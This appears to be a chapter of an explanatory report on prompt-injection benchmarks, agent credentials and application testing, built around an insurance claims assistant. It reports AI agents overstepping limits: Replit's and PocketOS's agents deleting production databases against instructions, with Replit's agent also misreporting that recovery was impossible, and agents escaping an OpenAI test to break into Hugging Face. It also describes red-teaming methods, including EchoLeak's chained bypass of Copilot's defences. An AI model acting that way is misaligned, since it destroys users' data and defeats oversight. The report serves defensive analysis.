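Many current tests follow the design of *AgentDojo* (2024), which researchers at ETH Zurich built. It has 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases, set in simulations of office work, banking, travel booking and Slack messaging. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how a test works. The agent gets a harmless task, such as summarising unread emails. The tester places an injected goal, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server, where untrusted text would naturally appear. After the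 run, a program inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account to see what the agent did.

The tester first runs the harmless tasks without an attack to measure the agent's utility, the share of tasks it completes. The tester then repeats the tasks with the injected text and records the utility under attack and the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

If evaluators measured only attack success, an agent that does nothing would score well. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test of PromptGuard, a filter that discards any email or document it flags. PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than a rival defence, but the agent using it completed only 16% of its users' tasks under attack, because the filter had often discarded data the agent needed. In the claims assistant, such a filter would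 protect the insurer's money but leave many customers without an answer.

*INFUSE* (2026), a newer benchmark of 40 software tasks, also reports utility with and without injections. It separates text that an attacker planted in files beforehand from text that appears while the agent works, for example in an error message. An agent may trust the second kind more because its own actions produced it.

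Scoring errors can greatly distort the results. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes a scorer that counts an attack as successful whenever the agent uses the attacker's target tool, however the agent uses it. That scorer gave a success rate of 21.7%, while checking the tool's arguments on the same runs gave 1.2%. For the claims assistant, the cruder scorer would count a correct payment of £640 as a theft. A separate fault made the success rate look too low by removing 91% of the attacks before they reached the agent but still counting them as attempts.

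### New attacks and repeated attempts

In January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which reports tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the most resistant models on AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks for this model using some of the office tasks, and their best attack succeeded 81% of the time on the office tasks they had held back. The new attacks also worked in the banking, travel and Slack environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the application.

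CAISI also broke the results down by goal. The average success rate across five injected goals was 57%, but the goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. An insurer would want separate figures for outcomes that differ this much in severity, such as replying to the wrong person and paying the wrong person.

The testers then tried each of the five attacks 25 times. The average chance of at least one success rose from 57% to 80%.

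If the attempts are independent, the formula given earlier for repeated claims, $1-(1-p)^k$, applies to attacks too. With a success rate of $p = 1\%$ and $k = 100$ attempts, it gives

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

A 1% rate therefore gives little protection to a mailbox that anyone can write to. But the formula assumes that attempts are independent, and real ones are not, so it can be badly wrong. The table compares its predictions with three sets of results. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for GPT-5.6 Sol come from Schneier's (2026) *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

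| Model and tester | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Forecast if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI | 57% | 25 | over 99.9% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

The formula overestimated attack success every time, probably because some goals and situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack always works in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99. The average chance of at least one success is 1%, whether the attack is tried once or 100 times in each scenario. More generally, if $p$ differs between scenarios, using the average in the formula overstates the result because $1-(1-p)^k$ flattens out as $p$ rises.

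Attackers can also do better than the formula suggests, because they learn from failures and reuse whatever works. An insurer might notice repeated attempts and block the sender, but an attacker could develop the attack on another application that uses the same model and send the insurer only the finished version.

### The competition and the automated attackers

Test sets go out of date as developers train models to resist known attacks, so some testers invite people to invent new attacks. In a Gray Swan competition in spring 2025, nearly 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, and more than 62,000 of the attacks succeeded (The Decoder, *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*). *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a later competition focused on indirect injection, in which 464 participants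 made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack generally counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply.

Participants' attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack worked against Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini in all 37. General capability predicted resistance poorly. Kimi K2 and Gemini had similar scores on a hard science exam, but attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against Kimi and 8.5% against Gemini.

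Attack success also varied by type of application. Across all models, attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts against agents with specialised tools, 3.1% against computer-use agents, and 2.5% against coding agents. The order differed for some models. Gemini was most vulnerable when operating a computer (16.2%, compared with 8.9% when using tools), so its overall rate would be misleading for a deployer that never uses it that way.

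Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to one-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while real attackers usually have to guess. But an attack counted only if the assistant's reply also hid the harmful action, which lowers the rates by excluding real losses, such as a stolen payment that the assistant mentions afterwards. Gemini carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply hid the action in only around half of those.

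The researchers also reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44–81% of the time, while none that had worked on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Attacks on Claude and GPT models succeeded again at least half the time when rerun on the same model. An attacker who reuses a working attack therefore has a far higher chance of success than the competition's average rate.

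Automated attackers now find more weaknesses than people do. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models and tested it against GPT-5.1 in a copy of the same competition. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) adds that GPT-Red also attacked a live AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in simulation, it cut the price of one item to $0.50, listed an expensive one at the same price and cancelled another customer's order. The vending machine is a reasonable comparison for the claims assistant because both take messages from strangers and can change what people pay or receive.

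### Why one score does not settle an application's risk

Published success rates for prompt injection against GPT-5.6 Sol range from 0.05% to 20%. The model fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the attacker addresses the model without hiding text in a document. About 3.8% of what OpenAI calls "stronger" injections succeed. In Gray Swan's test of indirect injection, the success rate is 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% within 15 attempts. The 0.05% figure is the least informative about unfamiliar attackers, because OpenAI uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its models.

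Filters also affect the result. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in a test with 129 browser scenarios when Anthropic's Auto Mode was on. Auto Mode scans incoming content for hidden instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions. Without it, the attack success rate was 3.7%, which is the more relevant figure for an insurer that builds its own scaffold around the API without similar protection. If the scenarios were a random sample of browser tasks, no successes in 129 would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3% with Auto Mode on (roughly $3/129$, at 95% confidence).

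The same test also changes the ranking of two models. In Gray Swan's general test, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.9% against the smaller Sonnet 5. In the browser test without Auto Mode, Sonnet did better than Opus, at 0.93%. A deployer that builds a browser agent without these filters might reasonably prefer Sonnet.

The attacker used in a test may work better against one developer's models than another's. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which Gray Swan replayed 85 recorded runs of coding and personal agents on the new model, with injections from Shade, its automated attacker. Gray Swan had trained Shade against Claude models, so the report advises caution in comparing models. A model that reacts differently from Claude could look safer in such a test than it would against an attacker trained on that model.

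A large number of attacks in a test doesn't guarantee variety either. Help Net Security reports that researchers retrained two versions of a small model, one on 7,132 successful attacks from one automated tool and the other on 4,282 from a second tool. In the worst case, new attacks hijacked the first version in 19 of 40 difficult tasks and the second in 11 of 40. Forty tasks is a small sample, but the version trained on more attacks was easier to hijack in three of the four setups. The researchers suspect that both tools kept rewording a few tricks. A vendor's claim that its agent withstood thousands of attacks therefore means little unless the vendor also says how many distinct techniques the attacks used. *AutoPI* similarly asks testers to report the number of attempts behind each success rate.

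The insurer's assistant has different tools, filters and potential attackers from those in all these tests, and no developer can put those details in a system card. The assistant reads emails from anyone, while a coding agent may read mostly files from colleagues. A fraudster seeking an insurance payment may try harder than a competition participant seeking a share of a prize, or may know much less about prompt injection.

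### What the scores are good for

A deployer choosing a model can still learn a lot from injection scores if one tester ran the same attacks on every candidate, as in Gray Swan's recent Frontier Hazard Tracker. Within 15 attacks, testers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

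A difference between 2% and 94% would probably persist in another scaffold. An insurer that wanted to use Nemotron to handle a public mailbox would need very strong protection elsewhere. The difference between 2.3% for Argon and 2.5% for its sibling, Gemini 4 Carbon, is too small to matter.

The competition's results support using scores this way. The order of the models stayed largely stable as attempts accumulated, and the main trends held when the researchers reran the successful attacks, although Gemini 2.5 Pro came out closer to the others. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such comparisons to users choosing a model for an agent. The comparisons can narrow the insurer's list to two or three models, which the insurer can then test with its own tools and emails.

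### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their organisation's documents and messages. Researchers at Aim Security discovered that a single email from an outsider could make Copilot send out internal data without the recipient clicking on anything. The flaw, which they called EchoLeak, is one of the best-documented injection flaws in a product that companies were already using.

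Copilot's integrations determined how much data was at risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that an attacker could extract anything in Copilot's context, the material available to it when answering. Rankiteo's *Aim Security* lists Outlook emails, OneDrive files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats among the data an attacker could reach. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports that the product's default configuration left users exposed.

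*EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes an attack that chained several bypasses to get past Microsoft Copilot's defenses, including one for a classifier that detected injected instructions and another for the removal of links from Copilot's output. Testing only the underlying model would have missed the second weakness, because the link removal was part of the application.

Commenting on the case, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) argues that data theft becomes possible whenever a system can access private data, read content that an attacker can influence, and send data out. The claims assistant meets all three conditions through its claims database, mailbox and email tool.

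Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the fix in May. Microsoft's 11 June advisory rated the flaw critical, according to SecurityWeek's *'EchoLeak' AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Customers didn't need to do anything, because Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers.

Nobody has reported harm. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* found no evidence of malicious use, and Microsoft said that attackers had not accessed customers' data. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also lists no exploitation in its assessment, which is included in the public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Much of this reassurance depends on Microsoft, which was best placed to check but had an interest in finding no harm. The flaw was open for at least three months after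 Aim reported it, and customers couldn't fix it themselves. An insurer that writes its own scaffold could fix such a flaw much faster, but only after finding it.

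## How do credentials and integrations change the possible harm?

EchoLeak was serious largely because Copilot could read so much. If Copilot had been able to read only one folder, the same hidden instructions could have exposed only that folder, even with the same model and system card.

If the claims assistant misreads one digit of a claim number and opens another customer's file, the possible harm depends on what its credentials allow it to do.

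| What the assistant may do | Result of the misread digit | Can the insurer undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read claims and draft replies | A claims handler gets a draft about the wrong claim | Yes, if the handler notices |
| Change claims | The assistant overwrites a stranger's damage report | Yes, if the database keeps old versions |
| Send email | The customer receives a stranger's personal details | No |
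| Issue payments | £640 goes to the wrong person | Sometimes, if the bank or the recipient cooperates |

SC Media's *Why teams must take a least-privileged access approach in the AI era* claims that the damage an agent can do is directly proportional to what it can access, and treats read-only access as much safer. This is about right for deletions and payments but underrates the risk of reading. When a deployer uses a model through another company's API, whatever the assistant reads goes to that company's servers. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case reported by NordLayer, a security vendor, in which a project's instructions directed a coding assistant to a file containing an access token. The file also held production passwords and a token for the human resources system. In each of 10 sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside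 AI service. The assistant was following instructions, so the main fault was keeping all those credentials in one file.

### One error rate, two payment limits

Suppose the assistant receives 10,000 messages a month from outside the company, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a wrongful payment, through either a mistake or prompt injection. That makes 10 wrongful payments in an average month. If $N$ is the number of messages, $p$ the chance of a wrongful payment and $L$ the largest payment the system allows, then

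$$\text{expected monthly loss} \le N \times p \times L$$

Raising the cap per payment from £200 to £10,000 raises the most the expected loss could be from £2,000 to £100,000, even though the model and its system card stay the same.

These figures are averages, and if errors are independent, about one month in twelve will have 15 or more wrongful payments. The formula also assumes at most one payment per message. An attacker with a reliable injection could send it 500 times and take £100,000 in payments of £200. To guarantee a maximum loss, the insurer also needs to limit the total the assistant can pay in a day or a month. After a bad storm, however, the assistant might reach that limit and stop paying when many customers have honest claims.

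A better model still helps, because halving the error rate halves the expected loss under either cap. A low cap also makes the assistant less useful. With a £200 cap, the assistant would have to refer the £640 payment for the ruined kitchen floor to a claims handler. An insurer that wants to automate most household claims can't set the cap that low, so it has to rely more on the model's accuracy.

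Fortune (2026) reports that a research team at T54 calls the difference between probably safe behaviour and an enforceable limit a "guarantee gap". The team argues that people who cannot limit their losses will sensibly give agents only low-risk tasks. A cap may therefore lead an insurer to automate more payments than it otherwise would.

### Whose authority does the assistant use?

The claims assistant works through a service account that can open every customer's claim. Suppose a man emails his neighbour's claim number and asks for a copy of the file. He can't open the file himself, but the assistant can. If it sends him the file, it has used the insurer's authority on his behalf. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into using its own authority for them. The claims database won't block this, because it checks only whether the service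 account may read the claim.

The insurer could instead make the assistant act on behalf of a particular user. The customer would log in, and the scaffold would receive a token that gives access only to her claims. The database would reject a request for a neighbour's file even if the model sent one. Many services do this with OAuth, a standard that lets users grant an application specified permissions without sharing their password.

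This is harder for an assistant that works from a mailbox, because anyone can forge a sender's address. The insurer might let it answer general questions by email and ask customers to log in for anything about a claim. That is safer, but some customers will give up or phone instead.

An application that acts with its user's access can still be a confused deputy. In EchoLeak, the outsider's email exploited the access of the employee who received it. Tying access to one user limits the loss to what that user can see, which could still be a great deal for a finance director.

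### Permissions that are dangerous together

Permissions can look harmless when someone approves them one at a time. Nicolas Blank of the consultancy NBConsult told IT-Online that an identity that can read several data sources, call management interfaces and retrieve secrets may allow combinations of actions that nobody considered.

For example, the insurer might first let the assistant update customers' bank details, which moves no money. Later, another team might let it issue payments, but only to the bank account on record. Each permission seems reasonable, but together they let a fraudster use one email to get the assistant to change the account and then send money to it. An assistant with ten permissions has 45 possible pairs, and few approval processes check them all.

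The insurer could give the two jobs to separate accounts, or have the payment system refuse transfers to bank details that changed in the past week. In SC Media, Ziv Karliner, who runs the agent-security company Pillar Security, suggests a similar control for invoices. He would let an agent read financial records and propose corrections, but require separate authorisation to change a vendor's bank details or issue a payment.

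### Coding agents with access to live systems

In July 2025, an AI coding agent from Replit, a software development platform, deleted a live database while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent also told him he couldn't restore the data, but he did.

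The model failed by ignoring the freeze and giving false advice about recovery. But the agent was working in development, the environment where programmers try out changes, and should not have been able to reach the production database that the live product used. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, agreed and announced the automatic separation of development and production databases, which does not depend on the model obeying a freeze. He told users the separation would prevent such deletions "categorically", The Stack reported.

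A similar deletion in April 2026 involved a stronger model. PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms, was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that one API call to the hosting company, Railway, deleted the production database and its volume-level backups. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was working in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it encountered a credential that didn't match. It searched for another, found a token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume that turned out to hold live data.

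Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and its instructions ruled out destructive commands unless the user requested them. The agent later listed the rules it had broken, but this is weak evidence about the cause, because a model will produce a plausible explanation of its behaviour whether or not the explanation is true.

The access design let a bad guess damage the live database. Crane says that PocketOS created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete data. He also claims that Railway offered no narrower tokens. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that the company did offer tokens for a single project or environment, but admits that the token creation process didn't make it obvious which to pick. Both may be partly right. A token restricted to staging should have protected the live database,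 but Abdelwahab's list of ordinary tokens doesn't include one limited to changing domains.

Railway recovered the data, apparently in full according to Tom's Hardware. Its dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

The cause of a December 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is more disputed. TechTarget cites a Financial Times report in which an anonymous source said that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had determined that it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Amazon says that it affected one service in one region. The company blames misconfigured access controls, not AI, and says that the same problem could have occurred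 with any developer tool or a manual action.

Amazon's explanation and the anonymous source's can both be true. An engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, which made the outage possible, and the agent may still have chosen the deletion. Any tool could have done the same damage with that role, but some are more likely to. Amazon told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that AWS now requires peer review for production access. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in blaming the permissions, but it evidently also thought they were worth fixing.

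### The Drift thefts

In August 2025, hackers stole data through Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft, without any error by a model. Cloudflare, a network services company, used Drift to let website visitors contact the company. Drift was connected to Cloudflare's Salesforce account, which stored customer support cases.

SecurityWeek reports that the hackers accessed Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June. They later entered Drift's cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens that connected it to customers' systems. The hackers then exported large amounts of data from Salesforce and searched it for more credentials (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). Google knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025).

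Cloudflare (2025) reconstructed its own breach from logs. The hackers first logged in on 12 August, explored the account for several days, and copied the text of the support cases on 17 August in just over three minutes. Customers sometimes paste tokens into support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse.

The access design mattered a great deal, because a tool for contacting the company held a credential that allowed it to read the text of the company's support cases. A perfect score on every prompt-injection test would have made no difference. Narrower access limited another part of the attack. Larsen and colleagues found that the hackers also used Drift's email tokens on a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They could reach only accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, not others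 in the same organisation.

A token's lifetime also affects the possible harm. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, three days after the hackers copied Cloudflare's data. Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for its connected services every week. If it had done so then, there would have been about a 65% chance of a replacement in the four and a half days between the first login and the copying. But the hackers could have copied the data on the first day, and weekly replacement helps little while an intruder can still read the vendor's current tokens. If the token had not had access to old support cases, the hackers could not have used it to copy them, however long it lasted.

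### An escape from a developer's own test

Credentials and network routes also mattered in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which arose in OpenAI's own cybersecurity evaluation rather than in a customer's application. IT-Online, citing OpenAI's preliminary account, reports that the models got through a restricted server for software packages, reached the internet, and then used stolen credentials and further security flaws to enter Hugging Face's production systems. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* puts the number of agents at roughly 700.

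The test ran with reduced safeguards, so its results can't be used to estimate how often a claims assistant would do something similar. They are still a good reason to assume that a capable model may use any credential or connection it can reach. The insurer could run its assistant on a server that connects only to the mailbox, the policy store, the claims database, the payment system and the model's API.

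### How common is excessive access?

1Password, which sells software for managing credentials, surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms in May and June 2026. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* reports that 71% said their agents could reach sensitive information. At about four in ten organisations, agents could reach data that no one had approved them to reach. Forty percent of developers gave agents access that continued after a task ended.

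In 1Password's survey, 33% of developers who use agents said their company had suffered a breach or security incident tied to "overprivileged non-human identities". That phrase also covers ordinary scripts and service accounts, so the figure isn't the share of companies harmed by an AI agent. 1Password benefits if companies worry about credentials, and respondents may not know exactly what their agents can reach. The survey is better evidence that broad access is common than of how much harm it causes.

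Deployers often have practical reasons for granting it. Jason Meller, a vice-president at 1Password, argues that people won't use secure methods unless they are also easy, which fits Railway's experience with its tokens. Short-lived credentials can also cause outages. One respondent described a major one that happened because an agent was using an expired credential and nobody noticed until systems failed.

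### Checks outside the model

Karliner argues in SC Media that a model's conclusion that an action would help with its task should never give it permission to take that action. Software outside the model should check each tool call first. For the claims assistant, it could allow a payment only if:

- an adjuster has approved the claim, and all payments on it add up to no more than the approved amount;
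- the customer's bank details have not changed in the past week;
- the total paid on the claim without a human's agreement stays within £1,000, and the assistant's total for the day stays within its limit.

These rules would stop the assistant from paying the same £640 twice or splitting £1,280 into two payments to get round the limit, but not from quoting the wrong policy or sending a misleading email. A program can compare two amounts far more easily than it can judge whether a paragraph is fair, so the insurer still depends heavily on the quality of the model and the retrieval to prevent those errors.

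The location of a check also affects whether an agent can bypass it. Railway's dashboard had protections against accidental deletion, but the PocketOS agent bypassed them by calling the API directly. The assistant could likewise bypass a check in the insurer's scaffold if it can run code and find the payment system's credential. Fortune's (2026) article on payments by agents recommends checking the rule where the money moves, so that a prohibition holds even if the application has broader access to the account. It adds that when one agent passes authority to another, the original limit should still apply.

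Human approval can catch errors that fixed rules miss, but it takes time and attention. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 monthly messages lead to a payment, and a claims handler spends two minutes checking each one. The checks would take 100 hours a month. If ten of the payments are wrongful, the handler sees one bad payment for every 299 good ones and could easily start approving them without looking. Asking for approval only for large payments or new bank details would save time and make each request more noticeable, but some small wrongful payments would get through.

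The approval also has to come from outside the agent. Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as one sent by text message or email. Email would be a poor choice for the claims assistant because it can read the mailbox and send replies. The handler should also see the claim record itself, because the assistant's summary may repeat the mistake that led to the wrong payment.

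Delays use less of people's attention. Railway's 48-hour period works well for a deleted database, since the owner will probably notice the loss within minutes. If payments had the same delay, a wrong payment of £640 could easily go unnoticed, and every honest customer would wait two days longer for their money.

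## How can a deployer test an application?

Before customers rely on the claims assistant, the insurer can check whether it stays within its limits and answers correctly. Much of the published advice on such testing comes from Singapore. In early 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched a pilot that matched 17 organisations using language models in their applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how the participants chose and ran their tests. IMDA drew on the pilot and on comments from more than 60 companies to write voluntary guidelines, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026).

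The pilot's organisers did not ask for the test results, so the pilot is evidence of what testers can do in a few weeks, but not of whether testing made the applications safer. Only three of the 17 applications used a model to direct an agent's steps. The Starter Kit also focuses on applications that produce text and leaves most coverage of agents to later versions. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*, Singapore has a separate governance framework for agents, with case studies added in May 2026.

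Singapore AISI's guidance of July 2026 covers both kinds of application. It grew out of discussions in an international network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists ten members, including the EU, Japan, Kenya, the UK and the US. The insurer can combine all this advice into one procedure. (Its figures below are invented, as before.)

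### Describe the configuration and list the harms

The insurer first records the exact configuration, including the date of the document index and the description of each tool. Without this record, nobody can tell later which version of the assistant passed the test.

The next step is to list harms. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) borrows four linked terms from safety engineering. An attribute is something a tester can observe, and a criterion is the limit it should stay within. A hazard is a condition in which an attribute is outside its limit, and a harm is what people suffer as a result. The insurer can start with a harm and work back to the hazard, the criterion and the attribute.

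| Harm | Event that leads to it | What to observe | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer can't pay for repairs | Her payment goes to someone else | Payee and account, compared with the claim record | No mismatches |
| A customer loses her privacy | A reply contains details of her claim but goes to a stranger | Personal details in outgoing email | No disclosures |
| A customer drops a valid claim | A reply denies cover that she has | The reply, compared with an adjuster's answer | No more errors than claims handlers make |
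| The insurer loses money | The assistant overpays | The amount, compared with an adjuster's calculation | No overpayments |

Starting from the harm makes the insurer less likely to measure whatever is easiest. Rismani and colleagues collected 791 measures of ethical qualities such as fairness and privacy from 257 computing papers. Of these, 57% assessed the model and 43% its output (some assessed both), and only about a quarter had their own measures of how users interact with the output. The researchers found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component to a harm users experienced. Their database search ended in August 2023, so it mostly predates agents, and newer measures may do better.

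*Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025; unrelated to the other paper with that title) recommends that each organisation write its own list of risks and check it with its legal, product and technical teams. A maker of aerospace parts might worry much less about hateful text than about wrong technical details, while the owner of a companion chatbot might have the opposite priorities. The paper also advises splitting a risk into finer categories only when they need different remedies, which keeps the list short enough to use.

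### Write test cases from real tasks

The best test cases come from old emails whose outcome the insurer already knows. Staff remove the personal details, and an adjuster writes down the correct payment, the facts the reply must contain, and any action the assistant must not take. The tests should include cases where the correct action is to ask a question or pass the email to a person.

Thirteen of the pilot's 17 teams had trouble finding or producing suitable test data. Public benchmarks helped in only five cases, mostly with general risks such as toxic content, because no public benchmark contains an organisation's own documents. To evaluate an assistant that summarises money-laundering alerts, the testing firm Resaro used 200 samples in English, 100 in Mandarin and 100 with realistic errors such as missing values or inconsistent numbers. The insurer could similarly include emails that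 lack a claim number, come from customers with two open claims, or quote the wrong amount.

It also needs emails from attackers. Another testing firm, Advai, ran public attack sets against CheckMate, a WhatsApp service that checks suspected scams, and then wrote 386 prompts specifically for it. IMDA reports that the public sets gave broad coverage, but the custom attacks were essential for finding weaknesses specific to CheckMate.

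A test case should pair a question with a description of the user asking it. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) put ordinary questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in those fields invented users with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. Another model then scored the same answers for safety on a seven-point scale, once without information about the user and once with the user's profile. For highly vulnerable users, adding the profile lowered the average score from about 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For users with low vulnerability, the score stayed about the same or rose slightly.

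To test whether users could close this gap by mentioning their circumstances, the researchers added one, three or five personal details to the questions and collected new answers. Scores for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, but scores given with and without the profile still differed by about one point. Choosing the details that professionals considered most relevant worked no better than choosing those that users said they would share, probably because the two lists were nearly the same.

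No experts checked the automated judge, which is a serious weakness because a judge that reads about poverty or illness may lower its score whatever the answer contains. The study also tested models rather than applications, and the claims assistant can look up facts about a customer that a chatbot can't. Still, the idea is easy to adopt. "An adjuster will reply within ten working days" is an acceptable answer to most people with a wet kitchen floor, but it could be dangerous for a customer who depends on an electric oxygen machine and mentions that water has reached the sockets. In her case, the assistant should alert a person immediately.

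### Build a safe copy

The insurer next builds the test copies of its mailbox, claims database and payment system. The copies should save outgoing email to a folder instead of sending it, and use credentials that do not work on live systems. The test environment should also contain no live tokens, because an agent may use one it finds, as the PocketOS agent did.

Singapore AISI advises evaluators to reproduce the application's memory of earlier conversations, and warns that tools may return malformed results or become unavailable. The insurer should therefore make its copies fail on purpose. For example, if the copy of the payment system records a transfer and then times out, the test will show whether the assistant pays twice. The insurer resets every copy between runs so that one run's payments don't affect the next.

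### Choose the measures

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Retrieval precision | Relevant passages retrieved ÷ all passages retrieved |
| Retrieval recall | Relevant passages retrieved ÷ all relevant passages in the store |
| Supported claims | Claims in the answer that the retrieved passages support ÷ all claims in the answer |
| Completeness | Accurate claims in the answer ÷ claims in the expert's answer |
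| Task success | Runs that end in the correct state ÷ all runs |
| Success on all *k* runs | Tasks that succeed in every one of *k* runs ÷ all tasks |
| Wrongful-action rate | Runs with at least one forbidden action ÷ all runs |
| Attack success rate | Attempts that achieve the attacker's goal ÷ all attempts |

Suppose three passages in the policy matter to the customer with the burst pipe: the cover for escaping water, the cap on flooring and the excess. The search returns five passages, including only the first two of these. Precision is 2/5, or 40%, and recall is 2/3, or 67%. IMDA suggests improving recall first, because models tend to be good at ignoring irrelevant passages. Here the missing excess clause could lead to a wrong payment, whereas the three irrelevant passages may do no harm. But the insurer shouldn't return everything, since An and colleagues found that more documents tended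 to make models less safe. When it scores the search, the insurer should also match passages by document and version, because if it compares only the text, a clause from the 2023 policy could count as a correct result for a customer with the 2025 one.

To measure supported claims, a person or a model splits the reply into separate statements and checks each against the retrieved passages. AI Verify Foundation cautions that a "faithfulness" score can mean either that the source supports the claim or only that the source does not contradict it. If the assistant promises payment by Friday and the documents don't mention timing, the promise fails the first test but passes the second. Neither test can detect that the documents are out of date.

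An average over claims can also hide a mistake in the most important claim. Changi General, a hospital in the pilot, summarises medical reports. The pilot report gives the number of polyps in a colonoscopy report as a detail that could invalidate an otherwise good summary if it were wrong. In the insurer's emails, the amount and the reason for a refusal should probably each have their own score.

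To measure task success, the tester compares the final database, payments and emails with the adjuster's answer. Singapore AISI recommends checking the order of tool calls if the application follows a fixed workflow, but checking milestones and the final state if an agent can choose its own steps.

Let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if task $i$ succeeds on run $j$, and 0 otherwise. For $n$ tasks,

$$\text{success on all } k \text{ runs} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\prod_{j=1}^{k} s_{ij}$$

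The insurer runs 300 tasks three times each. Of the 900 runs, 846 succeed (94%), and 264 tasks succeed all three times (88%). If every task had the same 94% chance of success, only about 83% would succeed all three times ($0.94^3$). The failures are therefore concentrated in particular tasks, so the insurer is more likely to be able to find and fix a common cause.

A deployer needs to count wrongful actions separately from failed tasks, because either can happen without the other. The assistant might fail a task harmlessly by referring an email to a claims handler unnecessarily. It might also open a neighbour's file before paying the right amount, which is wrongful even though the task succeeds.

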